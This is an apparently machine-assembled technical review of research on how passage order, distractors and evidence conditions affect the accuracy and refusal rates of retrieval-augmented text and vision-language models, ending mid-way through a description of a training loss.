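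Order may also have mattered little for simpler reasons. With weak distractors, Qwen averaged 80.3 percent over the five slots and 82.7 percent in the best one, so even perfect placement would have gained only 2.4 points over shuffling. Real results often include several relevant passages, so at least one is likely to be in a good slot. Llama 3.3 70B also answered about 72 percent of the questions with no passages and 74 to 75 percent with five, so the order of the passages could make little difference.

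An experimenter could separate these explanations by replacing the hard distractors with weak ones and repeating all five arrangements. If cancellation is the main cause, the differences between arrangements should grow. The evidence so far shows that a slot effect of about 4 points can nearly disappear in realistic prompts, but not that an effect of 16 to 26 points would. Liu and colleagues' reordering of distractors doesn't test the cancellation argument, because they never moved the gold passage.

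### Small differences and changed answers

Finding no significant difference does not prove that two arrangements are equally good. Researchers would also have to choose a margin, such as one point, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies within it. If 15 percent of the 1,500 questions change between right and wrong when the order changes, the 95 percent interval extends about 2 points in each direction, which is too wide to fit within a one-point margin.

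Cuconasu and colleagues also used shuffling as the baseline, although most systems use retrieval order. For Qwen with five passages, maximum relevance gave 48 more correct answers than retrieval order, or 3.2 points. Their test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, reduces for right-or-wrong scores to

z = (answers gained − answers lost) / √(answers gained + answers lost),

and a result is significant when z is above about 1.96 or below −1.96. A net gain of 48 would be significant unless about 600 of the 1,500 questions had changed. Retrieval order was therefore probably worse than the best arrangement for this model, even after some allowance for choosing the winner afterwards.

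The same formula suggests that many individual answers changed. Shuffling gave 37 more correct answers than retrieval order, a difference that Cuconasu and colleagues report was not significant. If they pooled all the questions in one test, more than 350 answers must have changed between right and wrong. If they tested each collection separately, fewer answers need have changed, but each test would have been less able to detect a real difference.

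Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, studied such changes directly in text-only models. They gave Llama-3-8B five retrieved passages, fixed the gold passage in one slot and reordered the other four. They found an order that gave a wrong answer for 50.8 percent of 1,000 questions when the gold passage was first, and for 84.4 percent when it was last. These rates may include questions the model got wrong in every order, so they are not flip rates.

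Average accuracy changed much less. The researchers compared seven ways of training or adapting the same model on three datasets, and shuffling the retrieval order lowered accuracy in all 21 cases, by 0.3 to 5.7 points. Cuconasu and colleagues saw the opposite with Qwen. The best order seems to depend on the model, its training and the prompt.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, also found signs that order matters. They hid short facts in text from randomly assembled books, retrieved 176 to 920 pieces of it, and compared accuracy with the same pieces in the retriever's order and in a reranker's order. In the 20 combinations of four text models and five prompt lengths, reranking raised accuracy in 15, lowered it in two and made no difference in three. Random book text probably contains few hard distractors, so the cancellation argument predicts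 an effect here. But each combination was tested on only eight questions, so a single answer changed the score by 12.5 points.

### Document number and order for vision-language readers

In 2024, the effect of image order was still a conjecture in this area. *MRAG-Bench* (2024) compared two image retrievers that found useful images about equally often, yet the answering model's accuracy differed by 2.07 points between them. *MRAG-Bench* suggested that the order of the images might be the cause, but the retrievers also returned different images.

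*mRAG* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the number and order of documents on 4,750 E-VQA questions and 5,000 InfoSeek questions. For each question, a retriever returned five Wikipedia articles, which Qwen2-VL-7B then reranked by relevance to the photograph and question. Reranking changes only the order of the articles when all five are in the prompt, but it can change which article is included when the prompt has room for only one. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 judged correct.

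| Reader and benchmark | One document | One, reranked | Five documents | Five, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, E-VQA | 39.01 | 41.77 | 39.43 | 39.66 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, InfoSeek | 36.92 | 37.60 | 37.78 | 38.02 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, E-VQA | 33.56 | 35.44 | 33.87 | 34.60 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, InfoSeek | 34.66 | 35.28 | 33.38 | 34.12 |

Supplying more documents brought little benefit. On E-VQA, reranking put the right article first for 66.4 percent of questions and in the top five for 80.8 percent, but Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 2.1 points when it received all five instead of just the first. Hu and colleagues conclude that a system should supply only the most relevant document. The table supports this for the reranked E-VQA results, but across all eight comparisons, going from one document to five raised accuracy in four and lowered it in four.

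Reordering the same five documents raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, or by 0.4 to 1.3 points with a second judge, InternVL3-14B. These gains are compatible with a large effect of position, because the reranker did not change the order very much. It raised the share of questions with the right article first by only 3.8 points on E-VQA and 1.4 on InfoSeek. If putting the right article first raised accuracy by 20 points, the expected gains would be 0.8 and 0.3 points.

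Hu and colleagues attribute their results to the readers' preference for early documents, but they never moved the right article while keeping the others fixed. Extra documents could have lowered the scores by adding distractors, even if the readers had no such preference. The absolute scores are also uncertain, because the judges disagreed widely. For Qwen2-VL-7B with one reranked E-VQA document, GPT-4.1 accepted 41.8 percent of the answers and InternVL3-14B accepted 17.7 percent.

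The researchers also tried giving the reader one document at a time. The reader checks whether the document is relevant, drafts an answer, and checks the draft, moving to the next document if either check fails. Compared with supplying one reranked document, this raised accuracy, as judged by GPT-4.1, by 3.9 to 5.3 points on E-VQA and 1.9 to 2.6 on InfoSeek. Each prompt contains only one document, but the order of the documents still determines which one the reader tries first. The method requires several model calls per question.

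More recent multimodal work includes *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), which audits how 18 models respond to reordered evidence, including ranked documents. Liu and colleagues tested whether a second gold passage makes order less important, using 240 InfoSeek questions for which the retriever had found at least two passages containing the answer. With ten passages in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored as follows:

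| Gold slots | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.8% |
| 4 | 37.5% |
| 9 | 34.6% |
| 0 and 4 | 51.3% |
| 0 and 9 | 53.8% |
| 4 and 9 | 41.7% |

This reader scored 9.2 points higher with one gold passage in slot 0 than with two in slots 4 and 9 (interval 4.2 to 14.6), so a second gold passage did not make up for a distractor in first place. The two gold passages nearly always came from the same Wikipedia article, and the researchers still chose their slots. Running all five arrangements from Cuconasu and colleagues on the retriever's unaltered top ten would show how much of this effect remains in a working system.

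## Relevant evidence alone, mixed with distractors, and absent

Asking the same questions with different evidence can show whether a wrong answer came from a retrieval miss, a distractor or a misreading of good evidence, which reordering the passages can't do. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Their benchmark, VLM-DeflectionBench, has 2,775 questions and also measures how often a model declines to answer, which they call deflection.

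### What each subtraction measures

| Difference in accuracy | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Gold only − no evidence | What the gold items add to the model's memory |
| Gold only − mixed with distractors | The cost of distractors |
| Mixed − retriever's real output | Missed gold items, plus any difference in distractors and order |

A further condition supplies only distractors. The evidence then supports no answer, so the useful figure is how often the model declines.

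The order of passages in the mixed prompts affects two of these differences. In *Lost at the End*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.4 percent on InfoSeek with only the gold passage and 29.8 percent with the retriever's top ten, a gap of 24.6 points. If the mixed prompts put the gold passage first, distractors account for 9.2 points of the gap and the retriever for the other 15.4. If they put it last, distractors account for 25.8 points and the retriever for −1.2, which would imply that missing half the gold passages slightly improved accuracy. Using the shuffle average for the mixed condition avoids choosing a position arbitrarily.

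An experimenter can separate the effect of position from that of adding distractors by comparing gold-only prompts with mixed prompts that have the gold items in a favourable place. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) made this comparison for text-only models. Ministral-8B's accuracy fell by 7.69 percent when distractors were added to prompts with the gold documents near the beginning, and moving the gold documents to the middle led to a drop of 11.04 percent.

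### How VLM-DeflectionBench selects questions

Moratelli and colleagues started with about 45,900 questions from six datasets and ended with 2,775. Of these, 1,646 came from InfoSeek and 826 from WebQA, which has text questions with both passages and images as evidence. The final set has only 1,246 different question wordings, because the same question can be asked about many photographs.

Four open models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, first answered every question without evidence. GPT-4o judged each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the researchers kept a question only if all four models answered incorrectly. They then supplied the gold evidence and dropped the question if all four still failed. They also removed any distractor that let one of the four models answer correctly, and required at least five distractors per question. Most of the text distractors came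 from Wikipedia pages that matched the photograph, and the image distractors were close visual matches. The distractors are therefore plausible, but the researchers did not measure how distracting each one was.

This filter also removes any question that one of the four models declined to answer, so it favours questions that models tend to answer. This probably makes these models seem more prone to guess than they are. Without evidence, they gave wrong answers to 88 to 94 percent of the final questions. They also have an advantage in the gold-only condition, because each question was one that at least one of them could answer from the gold evidence.

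In the main experiment, each mixed prompt had two distractors and an average of 1.9 gold items. Moratelli and colleagues shuffled the items at random and ran each question once. The result over 2,775 questions approximates the shuffle average for these short prompts, but one order per question isn't enough to measure the order spread or the flip rate.

### Correct, wrong and declined

The researchers told the models to rely on the supplied evidence and to answer only if confident. They report testing 20 models and list results for 19. The table shows seven of these, with the percentages of questions each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, in that order. Moratelli and colleagues call the four conditions parametric, oracle, realistic and adversarial.

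| Model | No evidence | Gold only | Mixed | Distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 4.7 / 91.3 / 4.0 | 54.9 / 41.6 / 3.5 | 34.0 / 55.2 / 10.8 | 4.5 / 81.0 / 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.2 / 92.3 / 4.5 | 61.0 / 33.9 / 5.1 | 45.2 / 49.5 / 5.3 | 2.4 / 83.9 / 13.7 |
| Ovis2-16B | 4.0 / 70.8 / 25.2 | 64.4 / 31.4 / 4.2 | 61.1 / 35.2 / 3.7 | 3.9 / 71.9 / 24.2 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 2.5 / 26.6 / 70.9 | 42.6 / 10.3 / 47.1 | 23.5 / 14.9 / 61.6 | 0.6 / 15.6 / 83.8 |
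| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7 / 28.3 / 65.0 | 49.1 / 9.2 / 41.7 | 32.1 / 8.5 / 59.4 | 0.7 / 11.1 / 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.0 / 65.5 / 7.5 | 59.8 / 13.9 / 26.3 | 51.0 / 20.5 / 28.5 | 1.7 / 22.2 / 76.1 |
| GPT-5 | 23.7 / 74.8 / 1.5 | 73.1 / 12.6 / 14.3 | 59.5 / 25.5 / 15.0 | 4.1 / 34.7 / 61.2 |

Adding two distractors to the gold evidence lowered accuracy by 9 to 23 points for every model except Ovis2-16B, which lost 3.3 points. The drop in accuracy doesn't show whether a model gave more wrong answers or declined to answer more often. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 13.6 points, and its rate of wrong answers rose by 12.9 points. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell by 17.0 points, but it gave slightly fewer wrong answers because it declined more often.

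Distractors may reduce some models' accuracy by much less than the main results suggest. Moratelli and colleagues also break down the results of four models by dataset. When relevant evidence is mixed with distractors, recombining those figures gives an accuracy of 41 percent for Claude Opus 4, 34 percent for Mistral and 56 percent for Keye-1.5-8B, another open model. These scores are 8 to 10 points higher than in the main results, and would mean that distractors lower accuracy by 8 to 9 points, about half the published drop. For Ovis2-16B, the two sets of figures agree. Its apparent robustness could therefore be partly an artefact, if the main results combine scores from different runs.

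The models differ most when the prompt contains only distractors. In this condition, Claude Opus 4 declined to answer 88 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-32B 14 percent. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about a quarter of the questions correctly from memory, but almost none when given only distractors. Declining follows the instructions, so it counts as a success on the benchmark, but a user who just wanted the answer would have been better off without retrieval.

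Moratelli and colleagues then varied the number of distractors from one to ten. Ovis2-16B's accuracy fell from 59.8 to 35.9 percent, while its rate of wrong answers rose from 36.5 to 57.6 percent. Mistral's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 18.3 percent, but the share of questions it declined to answer rose by only 3.9 percentage points. The gold item is also less likely to be near either end of a longer shuffled prompt, so some of these losses may be due to its position.

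They also compared text distractors with image distractors. On 266 questions with images as the gold evidence, Keye-1.5-8B scored 9.4 percent among image distractors and 0.9 percent among text distractors. With text distractors, the model declined to answer 83 percent of the time, so its wrong answers also fell, from 71.4 to 16.3 percent. They conclude that misleading text overrides correct images, but the text mostly stopped the model from answering.

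### When declining looks like robustness

A small difference between gold-only and mixed accuracy doesn't always mean that a model handles distractors well, because a model that declines every question also loses no accuracy when distractors are added. Moratelli and colleagues' test of different prompts shows how misleading a small difference can be. The weakest prompt gave no special instruction about declining, while the strictest required the model to refuse if it had any doubt.

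| Model | Prompt | Gold only | Mixed | Cost of distractors | Declined, distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keye-1.5-8B | No instruction | 68.0 | 58.7 | 9.3 | 21.0 |
| Keye-1.5-8B | Strictest | 37.5 | 36.2 | 1.3 | 77.2 |
| Ovis2-16B | No instruction | 63.0 | 57.9 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Ovis2-16B | Strictest | 52.3 | 50.9 | 1.4 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | No instruction | 66.2 | 57.7 | 8.5 | 57.6 |
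| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Strictest | 13.3 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | No instruction | 52.4 | 37.7 | 14.7 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Strictest | 40.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 92.2 |

With the strictest prompt, all four models lost less accuracy when distractors were added, and all four declined to answer more often when they should have. But Mistral's accuracy on the mixed prompts fell from 58 percent to 9 percent.

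Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the retriever finds the gold evidence. If it does so for a share p of questions, then

appropriate responses = p × (correct in mixed prompts) + (1 − p) × (declined with distractors only).

For Mistral, the strictest prompt does better only if the gold evidence is missing more than about 54 percent of the time. The retriever in *Lost at the End* missed it for 49 percent of InfoSeek questions, so the two prompts would be fairly close there. With a better retriever, the strictest prompt would be clearly worse. The formula weights wrong answers and needless refusals equally, which would be a poor assumption in medicine, for example.

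A model can also decline to answer because it fails to connect the image with the text. In one gold-only example, the passage describes the diet of the snake *M. tener*, and the question is what the reptile in the photograph eats. Mistral declined because the passage did not name the species in the photograph, while Ovis2-16B and Claude Opus 4 recognised a coral snake and answered correctly. A stricter or looser prompt would only change how often such failures lead to guesses instead of refusals.

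*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) made questions unanswerable by removing or altering their evidence. With ordinary prompts, vision-language models rarely declined to answer. They did decline when the image or text was absent, but they tried to reconcile evidence that was degraded or contradictory. A prompt with no evidence is therefore an easier test of declining than one full of plausible distractors.

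### Three conditions across eight datasets

In *MRAG-Suite*, Ji and Ng (2025) tested six models on eight datasets with gold evidence only, gold evidence plus distractors, and distractors only. They used CLIP to choose similar distractors. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models, which include Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Claude 3.5.

| Evidence | Distractors only | Gold plus distractors | Gold only |
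|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 4.0 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Technical plots | 6.5 | 26.4 | 32.6 |
| Slides | 1.8 | 17.2 | 15.3 |
| Business and science charts | 15.9 | 18.7 | 17.7 |
| Photographs of animals and objects | 22.9 | 20.6 | 27.5 |
| Fine-grained nature photographs | 15.5 | 23.2 | 22.4 |
| Web images and captions | 17.1 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| Scholarly PDF pages | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Mean | 11.0 | 19.3 | 20.2 |

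Distractors lowered scores by less than one point on average, far less than in VLM-DeflectionBench. Mixed evidence produced higher scores than gold evidence alone in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, and distractors alone did so in 11, although Ji and Ng state that scores with mixed evidence lie between those with gold evidence alone and those with distractors alone.

Some of these reversals look like errors in processing or scoring. Pixtral-12B scored 25.6 percent on the web questions with only distractors, 25.3 percent with mixed evidence and 0.9 percent with only the gold evidence. On the scholarly pages, the models scored between 35 and 64 percent in Ji and Ng's main results but no more than 12 percent in any of the three conditions. The small average drop in scores is therefore weak evidence that distractors are harmless.

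The result for documents and slides is more believable, because all six models did much worse without the gold page. For the web images, the models scored as well with distractors alone as in the other conditions, so much of that score probably comes from memory or guessing. Testing the models with no evidence and counting refusals separately would have helped to check this.

### When the evidence is a set of images

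*MRAG-Bench* (2024) pairs each question with a photograph that is hard to interpret, such as a car seen from an odd angle. The evidence is usually five more images, either gold images that people selected or the five that CLIP ranked highest. Scores are the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| | No extra images | Retrieved images | Gold images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.5 | 61.4 | 71.6 |
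| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 61.7 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.0 | 46.0 | 59.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 49.7 | 41.8 | 56.3 |

Gold images helped all 14 models, but retrieved images lowered the scores of nine of the ten open models below what they scored without evidence. Missed evidence alone can't cause such a drop, so the retrieved images must have done some harm. The four proprietary models still gained from retrieved images, though GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. These models are now old, but the comparison shows why a gap between gold and retrieved images can't be attributed to missed evidence alone.

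A model's accuracy with only gold evidence is not always its highest. On questions about objects with a missing part, providing one gold image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 47.6 to 31.0 percent, while people's accuracy rose from 58.8 to 83.3 percent.

Wu, Long and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual-RAG* that, surprisingly, unhelpful images sometimes seemed to help. They wrote 400 text questions about features that few photographs of a species show, such as the colour of a grass's anthers. A gold image shows the feature, while the distractors are other photographs of the same species. GPT-4o scored the answers and gave partial credit.

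| Model | No image | One gold | One distractor | Gold + 2 distractors | Gold + 9 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.0 | 43.2 | 33.3 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 35.8 | 41.5 | 31.6 | 37.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 37.7 | 16.6 | 43.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.8 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 45.6 | 46.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4 | 32.2 | 8.9 | 32.9 | 37.6 |

As expected, a gold image helped the open models, and distractors took away part of the gain. The proprietary models did worse with a single gold image than with none, then recovered when distractors were added. Wu, Long and colleagues conclude that these models can reason across useful and unhelpful images by contrasting them, and that a single image makes them too cautious.

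Caution explains only part of the drop, since Gemini lost 24 points with one gold image but declined only 7.4 percent of the questions. The instructions may also have affected the scores. Models given one gold image were told that it probably contained the key information, while models given several images were told that few or none might be useful. That warning could have encouraged them to answer from memory. GPT-4o and Claude never did better with one gold image among distractors than with no images, so memory could explain their recovery without any contrast between images. Gemini beat its no-image score by up to 7 points, which is better evidence that contrast helps. Testing the models with several distractors and no gold image would show how much of the recovery comes from the gold image.

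In a further test, photographs of other species lowered scores more than photographs of the same species. With nine distractors, Llama-3.2 scored 34.5 percent when they showed the same species and 27.8 percent when they were unrelated. A photograph of another flower may offer a competing colour, whereas one of the same grass without visible anthers does not. This could explain why the result seems to contradict the finding that similar distractors are harder.

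The gold image came first in all the mixed prompts above. Wu, Long and colleagues also placed it at random positions, and the proprietary models' scores still stayed flat as the number of images grew. The researchers infer that these models have no position bias, but an average over random positions can stay flat even if scores differ greatly from one position to another.

### Better evidence or a stronger reader?

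*CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to improve a system. Each of its 1,863 questions requires several pieces of evidence from Wikipedia articles and photographs. A question might ask, for example, which species of a plant genus have yellow flowers. The table gives the percentage of answers that are complete and fully supported.

| Reader | No evidence | Gold text and images | Gain from evidence |
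|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 58.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 66.1 | 41.8 |
| Gain from stronger reader | 4.5 | 7.3 | |

Gold evidence raised accuracy by about 40 points, while the stronger reader raised it by 5 to 7. Cai and colleagues conclude that accurate retrieval matters more than a better reader. However, the comparison is uneven because it sets perfect retrieval, which no real system achieves, against a single step between two related models from 2024. Gold images can also remove part of the reasoning a question requires. On questions where the reader must work out which object to look at, GPT-4o scored higher with gold images alone than with both gold images and gold text, probably because the right photograph had already identified the object.

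Real retrieval stayed well below this ceiling. With three different retrieval systems, GPT-4o scored 14.2 to 19.2 percent, less than it scored without retrieval. The weakest system's top five results included at least one gold item for 71 percent of questions, but only 32 percent of the gold items on average. When answers could earn partial credit, this system scored within 0.1 points of GPT-4o without retrieval, so part of the apparent harm comes from the strict scoring.

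*VELD-QA* (2026) separates missed evidence from distraction more directly, using newer models and questions about long documents. It measures how much accuracy falls when a model receives the top three retrieved pages instead of the gold pages. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost 35 to 39 points when the retriever missed a gold page but only 1.9 to 4.2 points when it found them all, so better retrieval would remove most of their loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 even when all the gold pages were present. In 87 percent of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it, so better retrieval would prevent few of these errors.

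Perfect retrieval can also improve accuracy very little. *Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from a long history of messages and images. The retriever found only a fifth of the gold messages, yet supplying all of them raised accuracy by 2.31 points over 173 questions. The median question had eight gold messages, but an answer often needed only a few of them, so the retriever could miss most of them and still find the decisive evidence. On the 133 questions with five to nine gold messages, supplying the images along with the gold messages raised accuracy by 18.8 points.

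## Adding unrelated images to a question about one image

When a distractor lowers accuracy, the model may have used the wrong item, or it may have found the right one and still answered incorrectly. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, tried to separate these failures. Their questions need no retrieval, because one image answers each of them and every other image in the prompt is unrelated. They found that telling a model which image mattered recovered little of the lost accuracy. With stronger evidence, they traced much of the loss to the way distractors alter the model's processing of the question.

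### The questions and the screen

Huynh and colleagues adapted 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five datasets. They took 3,554 questions about the sizes of computer-drawn objects from CLEVR, and 2,560 about counts, depth and spatial relations from CV-Bench. Another 1,500 counting questions came from MIMIC, 820 about where one object stands relative to another from What'sUp, and 618 on low-level perception from BLINK. They tested three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with each gold image alone and then with one, two, three and five distractors.

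Some questions no longer made sense with several images, so the researchers reworded them. For example, "How many organs are in the image?" became "How many organs are there?" They used the new wording for the single-image prompt too.

The researchers also screened out distractors that could help answer the question. CLEVR comes with a complete description of every drawing, so they could check its distractors exactly. For CV-Bench, What'sUp and BLINK, a vision-language model checked each candidate separately and rejected it if it showed any object mentioned in the question or could help answer it. MIMIC comes with distractors that lack the objects to be counted. In 1,619 CV-Bench questions, a coloured box marks the object being asked about, so the researchers drew similar boxes on the distractors to prevent a model from finding the gold image just by looking for a box.

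Screening the images helps keep the answer key correct, but it also makes the distractors fairly mild. In Visual Haystacks, a distractor may show the object that the question asks about. Ideally none does here, though the screening model may have missed small objects.

### Rotating the options does not shuffle the images

A model may be biased toward a particular option letter, so Huynh and colleagues asked each question several times, rotating the options so that the correct answer appeared once at each letter. Mean accuracy is the average over these rotations. Circular accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets every rotation right. With four options, a model that always answers A has a mean accuracy of 25 percent and a circular accuracy of zero.

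Rotating the answer options doesn't change where the images appear. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats sensitivity to option order and sensitivity to image order as separate problems. *Where the Image Sits* (2026) supports this separation with its finding that moving an image from before the text to after it changed about 41 percent of answers, whether or not the option letters changed.

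*Back to the Question* shuffled the gold image among the distractors so that it appeared in each slot about equally often, according to the paper's appendix. Its scores therefore approximate a shuffle average. The paper does not report accuracy by slot, and it did not repeat questions with the images in another order, so the order spread and flip rate are unknown.

### Longer prompts or competing content?

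Averaged over the three models and five datasets, mean accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one distractor and by 13.3 points with five. Circular accuracy fell by 19 points with five. The losses ranged from 6–8 points on BLINK to 23–32 points on What'sUp.

Five extra images make the prompt much longer, which could lower accuracy whatever the images show. Huynh and colleagues tested this by replacing every distractor with a black image of the same size, keeping the gold image's position and the number of visual tokens the same. Mean accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with one black image and 3.2 with five. About three quarters of the loss with real distractors therefore came from their content.

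The table shows mean accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All columns after the first are for prompts that began with five added images. The black-image scores are calculated from the reported losses.

| Dataset | Gold image alone | Real distractors | Black images | Gold image named | Model selects one, others removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 87.7 | 67.7 | 86.0 | 79.3 | 87.1 |
| CV-Bench | 78.3 | 66.9 | 75.4 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
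| MIMIC | 74.6 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 65.8 | 73.9 |
| BLINK | 64.8 | 58.8 | 63.7 | 54.5 | 61.2 |
| What'sUp | 97.1 | 74.1 | 94.5 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Mean | 80.5 | 67.4 | 78.1 | 69.7 | 76.7 |

MIMIC is the exception, since black images caused most of this model's small loss there. That fits an earlier result from Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026), who introduced MIMIC in *More Images, More Problems?* and attributed most of the trouble that models have with many images to sequence length. Counting improved when they averaged neighbouring visual tokens to make the sequence four to eight times shorter, but not when they removed detail from the images without shortening the sequence. The black-image results suggest that their conclusion holds for counting but not for the other four datasets.

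Das and colleagues also varied how many images held the objects to be counted. As the number of distractors rose from 1 to 34, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 79.0 to 66.5 percent when one image held the objects, and from 75.0 to 12.5 percent when two did. Huynh and colleagues used only one gold image per question, so distractors may reduce accuracy more than they measured on questions that combine evidence from several images.

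### Finding the image and using it

Huynh and colleagues next asked each model which image was relevant. With five distractors, guessing would be right 17 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly for 82 to 99 percent of questions, depending on the dataset, InternVL3 for 52 to 84 percent, and LLaVA-OneVision for 26 to 34 percent. With three distractors, LLaVA-OneVision chose the second image in 35 to 60 percent of cases, although the relevant image was in that position only a quarter of the time. The second image was always option B, so this could be a preference for the letter rather than the position.

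Selection failure could thus explain much of LLaVA-OneVision's loss, but it can't easily explain Qwen2.5-VL's, because that model identified the right image 99.4 percent of the time on CLEVR and still lost 20 points. Huynh and colleagues call this second kind of failure in-context corruption, meaning that distractors cause wrong answers even though the model can identify the right image.

To test this further, they named the gold image in the prompt and told the model to ignore the others. Qwen2.5-VL's mean accuracy rose from 67.4 to 69.7 percent, recovering 2.3 of the 13.1 points lost. When the model had to select the image itself and then answer with all six still present, it recovered 1.4 points. On the questions where it selected correctly, it recovered a quarter of the loss. They conclude that better selection cannot close the gap.

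But the average of 2.3 points combines opposite results. Naming the image raised accuracy by more than 11 points on both CLEVR and What'sUp, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to distractors there, and lowered it by 3 to 4 points on the other three datasets. The naming prompt itself probably reduced accuracy somewhat. With a single distractor, it lowered circular accuracy on CV-Bench from 68.6 to 41.7 percent. Its final instruction also differed from the ordinary prompt's, requiring exactly one letter without punctuation or explanation, and the researchers did not test this wording with the gold image alone.

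Comparing scores within each prompt avoids the problem. Between one distractor and five, Qwen2.5-VL's mean accuracy fell by 9.4 points with the ordinary prompt and by 4.5 points with the naming prompt. Telling the model where to look seems to have removed about half the loss in accuracy from the four additional distractors. They still interfere, but less than the headline figure suggests.

Removing the images that the model had not selected worked much better, and brought mean accuracy to 76.7 percent. Whenever the selection was correct, accuracy necessarily returned to its single-image level, because the model then received the same image, question and instruction as in the single-image test. Naming the selected image leaves the distractors in the prompt. The model has already processed them when it reaches the question, and an instruction to ignore them doesn't undo that.

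How well removing unrelated images works depends on choosing the right image to keep. LLaVA-OneVision did worse with removal than with all the images left in, because a wrong choice discarded the image needed to answer the question.

### Blocking the path through the question

In these prompts the images come before the question, and the model produces its answer from the last position in the prompt. Huynh and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-VL, more than 90 percent of the attention from this position goes to text and very little goes to the images. Visual information therefore probably reaches the answer mostly through the question's tokens, which attend to the images. The gold image received 57 to 66 percent of the question's attention to images when there was one distractor, but only 23 to 39 percent when there were five.

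Attention alone is weak evidence, because it did not always match the model's answers in earlier results. The researchers therefore used knockouts, which set the attention between chosen tokens to zero so that no information can pass directly between them. They applied knockouts in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28 layers (numbered from 0) and measured the effect on two groups of questions. The first group was 2,323 questions that the model had answered correctly with the gold image alone but incorrectly with five distractors. The second was 4,118 questions that it had answered correctly in both conditions. Answers in both groups were scored by the circular standard.

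| Blocked links | Failures repaired | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors to all other tokens | 56% | 5% |
| Distractors to the text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| Each image to everything before it | 10% | 57% |
| Distractors to the last position only | 3% | 2% |

Blocking the links from distractors to the text would correct about 1,090 wrong answers and make about 210 right answers wrong. The mask in the third row, adapted from Das and colleagues to stop images from influencing one another, would correct about 230 wrong answers and make about 2,350 right answers wrong.

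This comparison puts the mask between images at a disadvantage. The mask isolates the gold image as well as the unrelated ones, and it prevents every image from attending to the opening instructions or to the other images. The model had not been trained with these restrictions, whereas Das and colleagues applied their mask during training. Tian and colleagues had found that isolating images without retraining lowers accuracy.

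The ranking also depends on the layers. In layers 0 to 8, the mask between images repaired 29 percent of failures and the distractor-to-text block repaired 19 percent. Images may therefore interfere with one another in early layers, before the interference passes mainly through the question.

The text block covers all the text after the images, including the last position, and distractor content has few other ways to reach the answer, so the block's success is also less surprising than it looks. The last row of the table is more informative. Blocking the direct link to the last position repaired almost nothing, so most of the interference seems to have entered earlier, while the model was processing the question.

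Even cutting every link from the distractors in all 28 layers repaired only 76 percent of the failures. Since this stopped the distractors' content from reaching the answer, the remaining failures must have another cause, perhaps the gold image's later place in the sequence or the extra tokens that separate the images.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that knockouts in general show what happens when a path is closed, but not that the model normally uses that path. A knockout that repairs answers is better evidence of normal use than one that only breaks them. But all these results come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the other two models, which select images much less reliably, may fail differently.

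Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, attribute the harm to models mixing content from different images. Asked about a picture of yellow tulips next to one of red roses, a model chose the caption "yellow tulips and red roses". When they replaced the roses with blue irises, it chose tulips and irises. These errors show that content gets mixed, but not whether this happens in the image tokens or in the question's tokens.

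Their remedy runs the model once per image, with noise over all the other images, and combines the outputs. On Winoground, a test of matching captions to images, the remedy raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image score from 39.75 to 58.50. On three broader benchmarks, the average gain for the larger models was only about 0.4 to 1.1 points.

### Training the model to keep its answer

A knockout needs to know which images are distractors, and a working system does not. Huynh and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the same answer with and without distractors, a method they call answer consistency regularization. For each question, let p₀ be the model's probabilities for the answer options when it sees only the gold image, and pₙ its probabilities with n distractors. The training loss is

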